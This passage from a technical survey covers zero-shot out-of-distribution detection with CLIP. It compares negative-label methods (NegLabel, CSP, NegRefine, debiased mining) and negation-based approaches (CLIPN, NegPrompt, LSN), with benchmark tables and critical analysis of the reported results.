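The candidate labels are WordNet's nouns and adjectives, tens of thousands in all. Jiang and colleagues leave out other kinds of words because most either have a related noun or adjective or don't name a specific thing.

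Words such as "puppy" would cause the same trouble as they did for ZOC, so a selection step called NegMining looks for words that are far from the ID names. It encodes every candidate and every ID name with CLIP's text encoder, and takes minus the cosine of their vectors as the distance between them. For candidate $c$, with text vector $t_c$, this gives $K$ distances, which NegMining reduces to one number, their 5th percentile:

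$$d(c) = \text{percentile}_{5}\,\{-\cos(t_c, t_i) : i = 1, \dots, K\}$$

With 1,000 ID names, $d(c)$ is the distance to roughly the 50th-closest name. NegMining keeps the 10,000 candidates with the largest $d(c)$. It uses distance from the ID names as a substitute for distance from the ID images, which a zero-shot user doesn't have.

Using the 5th percentile of a candidate's distances to the ID names, rather than the minimum, prevents a single odd name from distorting the selection. Suppose the list consists of 999 animals and "daisy". Every flower word is close to "daisy", so the minimum would rule out the labels that are most useful for detecting photographs of other flowers. The 5th percentile ignores the closest 50 or so names and keeps the flower words, but it also keeps words that it shouldn't, such as the names of particular kinds of daisy. The choice makes little difference on the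 ImageNet-1k benchmark, where the average FPR95 was 26.81% with the minimum, 25.40% with the 5th percentile and 25.63% with the median.

### The score and the groups

NegLabel uses the score that Fort and colleagues applied to known OOD names, $I(x)/(I(x) + N(x))$, where $I(x)$ is the sum of $e^{s_i(x)/\tau}$ over the ID names and $N(x)$ is the same sum over the negative labels. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, and it must be low because there are ten thousand negative labels. A word whose cosine is 0.2 below that of the best ID name has $e^{-20}$ times that name's weight, so ten thousand such words together add only 0.00002 times its weight. At a temperature of 1, each word would have 82% of the best name's weight, and the score would barely depend on which words match.

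Jiang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 52.85% at a temperature of 1. Some rows of their temperature sweep look mislabeled, since FPR95 jumps to 58.93% at 0.025 and falls back to 27.05% at 0.032. But a temperature of 1 also did badly when they computed the score with the real OOD names, giving an FPR95 of 64.20%, compared with 14.69% at 0.01.

Summing over the ID names helps when CLIP confuses one ID label with another, as it did with the violin and the cello. One ImageNet photograph shows a husky in a shark costume. CLIP classifies it as a great white shark and also confuses the husky with an Alaskan breed, but all these names are on the ID list, so their total stays high. The measured benefit is small and mixed. Without the grouping step described next, the sum had a slightly better AUROC than the maximum (93.76% against 93.46%) but a slightly worse FPR95 (28.19% against 27.48%).

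The grouping step limits the effect of accidental matches. It splits the 10,000 words into 100 groups of 100, computes the score for each group together with all the ID names, and averages the 100 scores. Suppose an ID image has a cosine of 0.29 with its own class name, an accidental 0.32 with one negative label, and far lower cosines with all other words. In a single softmax over all the words, the accidental match has 20 times the weight of the correct name, and the score is 0.05. With groups, the accidental match lowers the score of only one group, and the average is 0.99.

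An OOD image that matches only one word would also score 0.99, so the grouped score works only if OOD images match words in many groups. A photograph of a wildflower probably does, because WordNet lists many plants and CLIP gives the photograph a fairly high similarity to a lot of them. The number of groups hardly matters, since FPR95 stayed between 25.4% and 25.9% with 50 to 1,000 groups.

NegLabel adds about a millisecond of computation per image. Mining takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and the user does it once for each ID list.

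### Where the gain lies

NegLabel reached an average AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40% on the ImageNet-1k benchmark with CLIP-B/16. The table compares its FPR95 with those of MCM and CLIPN, which trains an extra text encoder to represent negated prompts. The last column uses the real names of the OOD classes, as Fort and colleagues did.

| OOD set | MCM | CLIPN | NegLabel | Real OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
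| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 23.94% | 1.91% | 1.47% |
| SUN | 38.80% | 26.17% | 20.53% | 7.11% |
| Places | 46.20% | 33.45% | 35.59% | 25.32% |
| Textures | 58.50% | 40.83% | 43.56% | 24.88% |
| Average | 43.93% | 31.10% | 25.40% | 14.69% |

NegLabel beats MCM on all four sets, but its lead over CLIPN comes almost entirely from iNaturalist. Over the other three sets, the average is 33.23% for NegLabel and 33.48% for CLIPN, which does better on Places and Textures. (An appendix table in the same paper swaps CLIPN's figures for these two sets. The average is the same either way.)

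On iNaturalist, NegLabel does nearly as well as a detector given the actual names of the OOD classes. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the content of the datasets. ImageNet-1k has many animal and food classes, while the iNaturalist images show plants, so the two sets of class names are very different. Images in SUN and Places, however, often contain several things besides the labeled scene, and some of these can resemble an ID class.

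Another experiment supports this explanation. Jiang and colleagues ignored the ID names and counted how many negative labels had a cosine of at least 0.25 with the image. This score had an AUROC of 98.97% on iNaturalist but only 62.04% on Places. The plant photographs in iNaturalist therefore match far more of the mined words than ImageNet photographs do, and this count alone nearly separates the two groups.

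In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran NegLabel with a list of common English words instead of WordNet. Its FPR95 rose from 1.91% to 65.43% on iNaturalist but stayed about the same on Places, at 34.83%. A list of common words presumably lacks most of the plant names in iNaturalist, so the 1.91% depends on a dictionary that covers what the images show.

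Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet may contain the names of the OOD classes. They consider this fair if the dictionary is large enough, just as researchers accept zero-shot tests of CLIP on classes it may have seen in pretraining. The test is still valid, since any user can download WordNet, but users whose OOD images show new products or specialized equipment can't expect WordNet to cover them as well.

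NegLabel also improves on MCM with other class lists. With ImageNet-100 as ID, its average FPR95 is 12.84%, compared with 32.58% for MCM, and on the four narrow lists of cars, birds, pets and dishes it is at most 0.40%. In the near-OOD test with ImageNet-20 as ID and ImageNet-10 as OOD, NegLabel's FPR95 is 4.60%, compared with 13.04% for MCM and 13.93% for EOE. With the two datasets swapped, the improvement over MCM is smaller, from 6.00% to 5.10%. The hardest of these tests uses ImageNet-100 as ID and ImageNet-10 as OOD, and NegLabel's FPR95 there is still 40.20%, compared with 60.00% for MCM.

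### What each step contributes

Much of NegLabel's improvement over MCM doesn't depend on selecting words carefully. With 10,000 words drawn at random from WordNet and no grouping, the average FPR95 is 34.82%, nine points below MCM's. Mining lowers it to 28.19%, and adding grouping lowers it further to 25.40%. The next table shows how FPR95 changes with the number of words when grouping is used.

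| Number of words | Random words | Mined words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.00% | 99.24% |
| 200 | 40.97% | 46.20% |
| 1,000 | 35.69% | 36.14% |
| 2,000 | 34.99% | 30.42% |
| 10,000 | 34.69% | 25.40% |
| 20,000 | 34.23% | 26.56% |
| 50,000 | 34.03% | 31.67% |

Short lists of mined words work worse than short lists of random words. According to Jiang and colleagues, the words farthest from the ID names are also far from the OOD images, so the first hundred carry almost no information. Past 10,000 words, the error rises again because the additional words are closer to the ID names. Adding random words stops helping at around 1,000.

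The wording of the prompt matters more than mining does. NegLabel uses "The nice ⟨name⟩." for both ID names and negative labels. With "A photo of a ⟨name⟩." instead, the average FPR95 rises to 36.78%, and on Textures it rises from 43.56% to 72.11%, which is worse than MCM. Jiang and colleagues suggest that filler words make the text vectors of negative labels and ID names more similar, which makes the selection worse. They compared eight prompts on the benchmark's own OOD images and used the best one, so the reported average is somewhat optimistic for a user who can't run such a comparison. Part of the nine-point gain from random words may also come from the prompt.

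The source of the words also affects performance. A list of 370,000 tagged English words, randomly sampled down to 70,000 candidates, gave an FPR95 of 30.59%. Titles of English Wikipedia articles gave 47.78% and French titles 54.65%, both worse than MCM. Jiang and colleagues describe negative labels as robust across corpora and languages, which overstates these results. The method does carry over well between versions of CLIP. With the same settings, FPR95 was 27.92% for the smaller CLIP-B/32 and 24.81% for CLIP-L/14. It was 39.66% for ALIGN, a similar image-text model from another group.

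### Drawings and other unusual images

Negative labels help most on unusual-looking ID images, where MCM does badly. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on four collections of such images, using the usual OOD sets.

| ID images | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 70.13% | 27.42% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong) | 80.88% | 43.23% |
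| ImageNet-R (cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions) | 76.72% | 20.63% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 55.61% | 29.77% |

NegLabel's error is only two points higher on sketches than on ordinary photographs. It is even lower on ImageNet-R, but that dataset covers only 200 of the thousand classes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The error on ImageNet-A is much higher than on the other three datasets.

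Jiang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the sum over ID names. The low temperature probably matters as well. If an image's cosine similarity to its best ID name is 0.10 higher than to any negative label, its score is above 0.99, and a larger gap adds almost nothing. A sketch of a dog can therefore be less similar to "dog" than a photograph is and still score nearly the same. With MCM, any loss of similarity to the right name lowers the score.

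### A binomial model of the word list

Jiang and colleagues offer a simplified model of why more words should help. An image either matches a word or doesn't, depending on whether their cosine exceeds a cutoff, and the score is minus the number of negative labels that the image matches. The model assumes that an ID image matches each word with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other words. The number of matches among $M$ words then follows a binomial distribution with mean $Mp$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$. For large $M$ this is close to a normal distribution, which gives

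$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{M p_1(1-p_1)} - M(p_2 - p_1)}{\sqrt{M p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Suppose each word matches an ID image with probability $p_1 = 0.010$ and an OOD image with probability $p_2 = 0.012$. With 1,000 words, an ID image matches 10 words on average and an OOD image 12, with a standard deviation of a little over 3 for both. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is about 15 matches, and about 82% of OOD images fall below it. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 120, the standard deviations are 10 and 11, and the threshold is about 116, so only 37% of OOD images fall below it. The difference between the averages grows in proportion to the number of words $M$, while the spread grows only with $\sqrt{M}$, so more words make ID and OOD images easier to separate.

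At 50,000 words, the formula predicts an error of about 0.5%, but the measured error was 31.67%, worse than with 10,000 words. The formula assumes that every new word is as useful as the earlier ones. NegMining takes the words farthest from the ID names first, so later words are closer to those names and match ID images more often, and $p_1$ rises toward $p_2$. If the average $p_1$ over 50,000 words were 0.0116 instead of 0.010, the predicted error would be 79%.

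The words also aren't independent. If the 10,000 words consisted of 1,000 sets of ten synonyms that always match the same images, they would carry only as much information as 1,000 words, and the predicted error would be back at 82%. The random lists isolate this problem because random selection doesn't favor distant words, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ stay the same as the list grows. The formula then predicts a steady improvement, but the measured error barely changed between 1,000 and 50,000 words. A photograph that matches one plant name is likely to match many others, so once the list has many plant names, another adds little information.

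### Labels that are not in the dictionary

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, build the rise of $p_1$ into the model. Let $r$ be the share of the dictionary that the detector uses, and suppose that the gap between $p_2$ and $p_1$ shrinks in a straight line from its full size near $r = 0$ to nothing at $r = 1$. The separation between ID and OOD images, measured in standard deviations, is then proportional to

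$$\sqrt{r}\,(1-r)$$

The square root reflects the benefit of more words, and the other factor reflects the shrinking gap. Their product peaks at $r = 1/3$, which reproduces the fall and rise of the measured error. But the measured optimum of 10,000 words is at most a fifth of WordNet's nouns and adjectives, so the straight line is only a rough approximation.

In this model, the lowest achievable error depends mainly on how many candidates there are and how likely an OOD image is to match one. Chen and colleagues found that using a larger dictionary doesn't reliably help. Larger dictionaries mostly add uncommon words and near-synonyms. No photograph matches "metaphysics" or "central limit theorem", and CLIP can't recognize most people by name. Near-synonyms match the same images as words already on the list.

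Chen and colleagues make up labels by combining an adjective with a broad category, such as "white creature", "valuable item" or "communal place". "White creature" fits animals of many species, so an OOD image is more likely to match it than the name of one species. These labels also group images by property rather than by kind, so they overlap less with the existing words. The new set, called a conjugated semantic pool (CSP), lowered the average FPR95 by 7.89 points compared with NegLabel, to about 17.5%.

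### Words that describe ID images

Some negative labels match ID images for good reasons. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) examines ImageNet photographs that CSP wrongly rejects and finds three kinds of cause. The similarities below are cosines multiplied by 100.

| ID image | Best ID name | Best negative label | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | daisy, 31.9 | blue-eyed African daisy, 34.8 | The label is a kind of daisy |
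| Beach | beach, 27.5 | Costa Rica, 31.5 | The label is a proper noun |
| Bee on a flower | bee, 30.2 | tickseed sunflower, 31.9 | Both labels are right |
| Leaf-shaped necklace | necklace, 28.9 | pinnate-leaved item, 29.1 | Both labels fit one object |

CLIP tends to prefer a specific label to a general one, which is why the wrong daisy label scores higher than the right one. Grouping the labels doesn't help with the bee photograph, because a photograph of a flower matches flower names in many groups. Made-up labels can also match unintended images. "Pinnate-leaved item" fits OOD plants of many species, but it also fits leaf-shaped jewelry such as the necklace.

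Ansari and colleagues clean the list with a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They ask it whether each negative label is a proper noun, and then whether the label is a subcategory of any of the ten ID names closest to it. They remove the label if either answer is yes. They argue that dropping proper nouns does little harm, because an OOD picture of Tobago will still match "island". WordNet has its own hierarchy of categories, but it puts "African daisy" and "daisy" on the same level and files some kinds of mushroom under "fungus" and others under "fungus genus".

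For images that truly match both an ID name and a negative label, they add a second score. It takes the five best ID names and the five best negative labels, joins them into 25 phrases such as "bee and tickseed sunflower", and compares each phrase with the negative label alone:

$$S_{\text{MM}}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{\cos(x,\,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(x,\,t_{ij})/\tau} + e^{\cos(x,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

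Here $\cos(x, t_{ij})$ is the image's similarity to the joint phrase and $\cos(x, t_j)$ is its similarity to negative label $j$. If adding "bee" to the negative label makes it fit the image better, the image probably contains a bee. For the photograph above, the similarity rises from 31.9 to 34.4, which gives a score of 0.92. A phrase that fits no better than the negative label alone gives 0.5. The final score is the NegLabel score plus twice $S_{\text{MM}}$.

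Longer text tends to have a higher similarity with any image, as Lee and colleagues found with meaningless strings. The joint phrase is always longer than the negative label, so $S_{\text{MM}}$ may also be high for some OOD images, especially because it takes the best of 25 phrases. The phrases also differ between images, so the detector has to run the text encoder at test time, which NegLabel avoids.

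Ansari and colleagues tested these methods on cleaner OOD sets than the usual four. They inspected SUN, which Bitterwolf and colleagues had not covered, and found that 26.2% of its images belong to an ImageNet-1k class. They therefore kept only iNaturalist from the old benchmark and added OpenImage-O, NINCO, and a set called Clean, made up of the truly OOD images among those that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected by hand. The table gives FPR95.

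| OOD set | MCM | CLIPN | NegLabel | CSP | NegRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 19.11% | 1.91% | 1.54% | 1.47% |
| OpenImage-O | 41.03% | 30.36% | 28.62% | 28.94% | 23.85% |
| Clean | 57.79% | 41.56% | 41.22% | 38.75% | 33.18% |
| NINCO | 79.33% | 66.51% | 68.70% | 68.65% | 61.96% |
| Average | 52.59% | 39.39% | 35.11% | 34.47% | 30.12% |

CSP's lead over NegLabel shrinks from 7.89 points on the old benchmark to 0.64 points here. Some of the larger lead was probably real, because labels that join an adjective to "item" suit the Textures classes, which are themselves adjectives. But labels such as "communal place" also help CSP reject the contaminated scene photographs, and the old benchmark counts those rejections as correct.

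NegLabel's lead over CLIPN again comes from iNaturalist alone. Over the other three sets, NegLabel averages 46.18% and CLIPN 46.14%. NegRefine averages 39.66% on those sets, so its improvement is more general than the earlier ones, but it still accepts 61.96% of the NINCO images.

### Correcting a biased selection

Peng and colleagues object to the selection rule itself because a low cosine between two text vectors doesn't guarantee that the words are unrelated, so some of the farthest words may still describe ID classes. They propose correcting for such words statistically instead of trying to find them. They borrow this idea from positive-unlabeled learning, which trains classifiers on positive examples and an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives.

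They treat the dictionary as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ of the words is related to the ID classes and the rest is truly negative. For any quantity, the average over the whole dictionary is then $\pi$ times the average over related words plus $1-\pi$ times the average over negative ones. Rearranging gives the average over negative words without having to identify them:

$$\text{average}_{\text{negative}} = \frac{\text{average}_{\text{dictionary}} - \pi\,\text{average}_{\text{related}}}{1-\pi}$$

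Each word gets a weight of $e^{\cos/\tau}$ in the softmax. If this weight averages 3 over the dictionary and 4 over related words, and $\pi$ is 0.5, it averages 2 over negative words.

Peng and colleagues estimate the dictionary average from 12,000 words in the dictionary's densest regions, where a word's 100 nearest neighbors are close by. For the related words, they use the text vectors of the ID names with a little random noise added. They set $\pi$ to 0.5 and average over 100 groups, as NegLabel does.

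On the usual benchmark, the average FPR95 fell from 25.40% to 22.37%. Nearly all of the gain came from SUN, Places and Textures, the three contaminated sets, because there was almost no room to improve on iNaturalist. The method also did better than NegLabel on all four collections of unusual ID images, by 1.3 to 4.5 points. With the list of common English words, its FPR95 was 42.78%, compared with 48.06% for NegLabel.

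The correction formula probably isn't responsible for most of this. The noisy ID vectors are almost the same as the ID vectors already in the score, so the subtracted term is nearly proportional to $I(x)$. Let $R = N_b(x)/I(x)$, where $N_b(x)$ is the total weight of the words in group $b$. For each group, NegLabel's score is $1/(1+R)$. With 120 words per group, 1,000 ID names and $\pi = 0.5$, the corrected score works out to about

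$$\frac{1}{0.88 + 2R}$$

Both scores fall as $R$ rises, so within a group they rank images in the same order, apart from the noise. Their rankings can differ only because of the averaging over groups, and the difference should be modest. This fits the finding that the results are stable over a wide range of $\pi$. The improvement more likely comes from the new choice of words, which no longer depends on distance from the ID names.

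That choice seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' argument, because near-synonyms are most common in the densest regions of a dictionary. Peng and colleagues cite CSP but leave it out of their main comparison, although CSP's reported error on the same benchmark is about five points lower than their own method's. No test on cleaner sets compares the two methods.

### Negative labels in object detectors

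*NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) extends negative labels to object detectors, which locate and label each object in a picture separately. The system is not zero-shot, because it tunes its prompts on labeled ID images. Its FPR95 on objects from OpenImages was 23.3% with 20 labels proposed by a language model and 42.4% with 20 labels mined from a dictionary using NegLabel's method.

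## Negated prompts and CLIP's weak grasp of "not"

Negative labels help detect OOD images by naming other things they might show. Negating the ID names would be simpler. For the class "dog", a detector could compare the image with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of no dog", and reject the image if the negated text fits better. This would not require a dictionary, a language model or a guess about what the OOD images show. It would even work with a single ID name, where MCM gives every image the same score.

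Let $s_i^{\text{no}}(x)$ be the image's cosine with the negated prompt for class $i$. A softmax over this and the ordinary cosine $s_i(x)$ gives the probability that the class is absent:

$$p_i^{\text{no}}(x) = \frac{e^{s_i^{\text{no}}(x)/\tau}}{e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + e^{s_i^{\text{no}}(x)/\tau}}$$

The detector depends only on the difference between the two cosines. It works if this difference is positive for images without a dog and negative for images with one, but plain CLIP does not meet this condition.

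### What "not" does to CLIP's similarities

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared a photograph of an elephant with the sentences "not a photo of an elephant" and "not a photo of a dog". Only the second is true, but the softmax gave the first a probability of 1.00. They also found that "not a photo of a cat" matched a photograph of a cat better than one of a tiger, the reverse of what a detector needs.

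The word "not" has some effect on CLIP's scores. For a picture showing neither a dog nor a cat, CLIP gave "a photo of a dog" a probability of 0.71 and "a photo of a cat" 0.29. When Nie and colleagues changed the second text to "not a photo of a cat", the second text's probability rose to 0.66. If the softmax used CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, "not" raised the cosine by about 0.016. In the elephant example, swapping one animal for the other changed the cosine by more than 0.05.

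A small shift like this doesn't help detection if it is the same for every class. Suppose adding "no" moves each class's text vector by roughly the same vector $d$. For an image with vector $v$, the difference $s_i^{\text{no}} - s_i$ is then about $v \cdot d$ for every class, so it doesn't indicate whether the image shows a dog.

In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar check on all the dog images in CIFAR-10. The images should match the texts "dog" and "no cat" but not "cat" and "no dog". In plain CLIP, the four sets of similarities overlapped too much to show this pattern.

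### Larger tests of negation

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. For each image, they listed objects it shows and objects that often appear with those but are absent. They used templates to turn these lists into captions, and a language model rephrased the captions to sound natural.

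In the multiple-choice task, a model picks the correct description of an image from four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Of five CLIP-B/32 models, OpenAI's original scored highest, with 39% on COCO. On VOC2007, another photograph collection, the original CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description said an object was present, and 3% of the time when it only said one was absent.

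A result so far below chance suggests that the model matches the nouns and ignores "not". Suppose a picture shows a dog and no cat. The correct answer is "This image does not include a cat", and one wrong answer is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" gives the wrong answer a higher similarity score because it names something in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake.

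Accuracy stayed about the same across image encoders ranging from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and two newer image-text models, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better. On chest X-rays, the accuracy of two medical models fell by 15.8% and 33.2% when the question changed from which condition the image shows to whether it shows a given condition.

Negation appears to hurt CLIP less in image search. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a phrase about an absent object to COCO captions, the share of queries with the right image among the top five fell from 54.8% to 48.0%. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that this measure counts only one image as correct, although many COCO images may fit a query such as a clean kitchen with no people. They instead had a multimodal language model judge whether each retrieved image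 fits the query and whether the excluded object is missing. CLIP's top image fit the query in 47.2% of cases, and in 40.3% it also lacked the excluded object.

About 85% of the images that fit the query also satisfied the negation, which isn't surprising, since most pictures lack any given object. The multiple-choice result is more relevant to OOD detection because a prompt like "a photo of no dog" contains only the negation, while a search query describes a whole scene.

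### Why CLIP neglects negation

One cause is that captions seldom mention what is absent. *Know "No" Better* (2025) counted negation terms in LAION-400M, a web dataset used to train public versions of CLIP, and found them in only about 0.704% of captions. Those captions often had little to do with their images.

CLIP's training task also does little to teach it the meaning of "not". CLIP learns by choosing the right caption for an image from a batch, and a batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". Sammani and colleagues explain that matching the content words is therefore enough to get a low loss.

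Training on more negated captions alone might not fix CLIP's weak grasp of "not". "A photo with no dog" is true of most images in a batch, so it does little to identify the one it is paired with, yet the contrastive loss penalizes its similarity to all the others.

CLIP's text encoder does represent negation internally. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model negate them, and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's hidden states to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. At the fourth layer, its accuracy was at least 99% for all three versions of CLIP they tested. An earlier study, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024), found that in the first few layers the encoder processes negation mainly at the position of the negating word.

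A direction that all negated sentences share could be just the common shift $d$, which carries no information about dogs. Finding it therefore doesn't show that CLIP can match a negated sentence to the right images. Still, Sammani and colleagues improved image search by pushing the hidden states along this direction. On 900 short queries, the share of correct top results rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for a model fine-tuned on 12 million examples. They write that their method beats all the alternatives, but when either of two smaller models judged the results, the fine-tuned model had a higher share of correct top results.

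### CLIPN trains a second text encoder

CLIPN, by Wang and colleagues, keeps CLIP's image and text encoders frozen and adds a copy of the text encoder that handles only negated text. They trained this "no" encoder for ten epochs on CC3M, a collection of web images with captions. They started from a public CLIP model trained on the LAION-2B dataset, not OpenAI's original.

The "no" encoder receives a negated version of each caption, so "a dog on a beach" might become "a photo without a dog on a beach". Wang and colleagues first wrote a pool of such phrases by hand. In the main version, they replaced the embeddings of the negating words with 16 vectors learned during training.

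Let $v_i$ be the vector of image $i$, $t_j$ the ordinary vector of caption $j$, and $t_j^{\text{no}}$ the vector from the "no" encoder. As in the two-way softmax above, the probability that caption $j$ does not describe image $i$ is

$$p_{ij}^{\text{no}} = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot t_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{v_i \cdot t_j/\tau} + e^{v_i \cdot t_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}$$

The image-text binary-opposite loss makes this probability low for an image's own caption and high for the other captions in a batch of $N$ pairs:

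$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{itbo}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 - p_{ii}^{\text{no}}\right) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \ne i} \log p_{ij}^{\text{no}}$$

CLIP's original loss works like one multiple-choice question per image, while the loss for negated captions is a separate yes-or-no question for every image-caption pair, so a negated caption can be true of many images. Some labels are wrong, because two images in a batch may both show a dog on a beach, and the loss then treats "no dog on a beach" as true of both.

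The text semantic-opposite loss pushes the two vectors of each caption apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tso}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(2 - \lVert t_i - t_i^{\text{no}} \rVert_2\right)$$

This loss reaches zero when the two vectors point in opposite directions. (The paper's formula subtracts the whole sum from a single 2, so it doesn't reach zero as described in the text, but the gradients are the same.) Training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

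The two losses partly conflict. CLIP's cosines are usually positive even for unrelated pairs, say 0.15. If the "no" vector were exactly opposite the "yes" vector, its cosine with the same image would be −0.15, and the softmax would favor "yes" for an unrelated caption. The "no" vector therefore can't be exactly opposite. The second loss still raised the average AUROC on the ImageNet-1k benchmark from 91.01% to 93.10%.

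### Two ways to combine the answers

At test time, CLIPN passes each class name through both text encoders once and averages over several prompts. Each image then has a classification probability $p_i$ and a "no" probability $p_i^{\text{no}}$ for each class $i$.

The competing-to-win rule uses only the class $\hat{y}$ with the highest classification probability:

$$S_{\text{CTW}} = 1 - p_{\hat{y}}^{\text{no}}$$

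It accepts the image if this score is at least one half. The agreeing-to-differ rule uses all the classes, and weights each "yes" probability by the classification probability:

$$S_{\text{ATD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\left(1 - p_i^{\text{no}}\right)$$

The remainder, $1 - S_{\text{ATD}}$, becomes the probability of an extra "unknown" class, and the detector rejects the image if this exceeds every $p_i$.

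For example, suppose the classification probabilities for three names are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the "yes" probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. Competing-to-win gives 0.60 and accepts the image. Agreeing-to-differ gives 0.395, which leaves 0.605 for "unknown", so the detector rejects the image.

Neither rule needs ID images to set a threshold, which helps a user who has only class names. However, agreeing-to-differ could fail on long lists of similar classes. If ten dog breeds each have a classification probability of 0.10 and a "yes" probability of 0.85, "unknown" gets 0.15 and beats every breed, despite the high "yes" probabilities.

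AUROC and FPR95 don't test these cutoffs, because they use only the scores. Wang and colleagues counted errors directly, with CIFAR-10 as the ID list and CIFAR-100 as OOD. Agreeing-to-differ wrongly accepted 45 images, against 171 for the maximum softmax probability at a threshold of 0.9. A rule that rejected more ID images would also get a lower count, so this alone doesn't show that the cutoff is well placed.

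### CLIPN's results

The table shows the ImageNet-1k results with CLIP-B/16.

| OOD set | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, competing-to-win | AUROC, agreeing-to-differ | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, competing-to-win | FPR95, agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.61% | 90.88% | 95.27% | 30.91% | 28.58% | 23.94% |
| SUN | 92.57% | 89.38% | 93.93% | 37.59% | 31.64% | 26.17% |
| Places | 89.77% | 86.85% | 92.28% | 44.69% | 37.55% | 33.45% |
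| Textures | 86.11% | 78.28% | 90.93% | 57.77% | 56.59% | 40.83% |
| Average | 90.76% | 86.35% | 93.10% | 42.74% | 38.59% | 31.10% |

Agreeing-to-differ is better than MCM on every set. Competing-to-win has a lower FPR95 than MCM but also a lower AUROC. Relying on a single class probably hurts when the classifier picks the wrong one.

CLIPN's 11.64-point lead over MCM may come partly from a different CLIP model. Wang and colleagues tested CLIPN on a LAION-2B model but copied MCM's figures from the original paper, which used OpenAI's CLIP. The choice of model makes a large difference, since max-logit had an FPR95 of 52.49% on the LAION-2B model and 69.08% in the original MCM experiments. CLIPN's 21-point lead over max-logit is a fair comparison because both used the same model, but max-logit is a weak baseline on ImageNet-1k.

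The trained encoder matters more than the learned wording. With the handwritten "no" phrases, agreeing-to-differ still reached an average AUROC of 91.53%, and on Textures these phrases did better than the learnable vectors (92.15% against 90.93%).

CLIPN does not outperform MCM on all images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared several detectors, apparently with CIFAR-100 as the ID list. CLIPN's FPR95 was worse than MCM's on photographs of house numbers (71.72% against 64.45%) but much better on CIFAR-10 images (50.67% against 78.36%).

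Jiang and colleagues report the same averages for CLIPN and list it among the zero-shot methods that require no training. CLIPN does require training, but like ZOC it still counts as zero-shot because the training uses no ID images or list of ID classes. A user can give the model any list of class names without retraining it.

### Negative prompts learned from ID images

NegPrompt and LSN, both from 2024, learn negated prompts without a second encoder. They train on labeled ID images, so neither is zero-shot, but they show the effect of learned negation.

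Both keep CLIP frozen and replace the words around the class name with learnable vectors. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train NegPrompt on 16 images per ID class, or 16,000 images for ImageNet-1k. They first learn an ordinary, positive prompt, freeze it, and then learn two negative prompts that all the classes share. Three losses shape the negative prompts:

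- One makes each ID image match all the negative prompts equally well.
- One keeps each negative prompt close to the positive prompt of its class.
- One keeps the negative prompts of the same class apart from each other.

The first loss only evens out an ID image's similarities to the negative prompts. Li, Pang and colleagues write that it pushes the negative prompts away from ID images, but an image with a cosine of 0.30 to every negative prompt has the same loss as an image with a cosine of 0.10 to every one.

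NegPrompt's score is MCM with the negative prompts added to the denominator. Its average FPR95 on the ImageNet-1k benchmark was 23.01%, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel, which uses no ID images. This is about 16 points lower than with the positive prompts alone, whose four FPR95 figures average 38.94%. The paper's table gives that average as 51.68%, so the paper overstates the improvement as about 28 points.

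LSN, by Nie and colleagues, learns three separate negative prompts for each class. Its loss makes an image less similar to the negative prompts of its own class than to those of other classes. The score is the highest softmax probability over the positive prompts minus the lowest over the negative ones. On ImageNet-1k, its best version had an FPR95 of 30.22%, close to CLIPN's 31.10%. With ImageNet-100 as the ID list, LSN had an FPR95 of 8.56%, compared with 32.58% for MCM. However, learned positive prompts alone reached 14.86%, so the negative prompts account for about a quarter of the improvement over MCM.

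### Negation or a learned direction

A learned "no" might negate any class name, or it might be a vector that happens to lie closer to images outside the class than to images in it, regardless of what the prompt's words mean.

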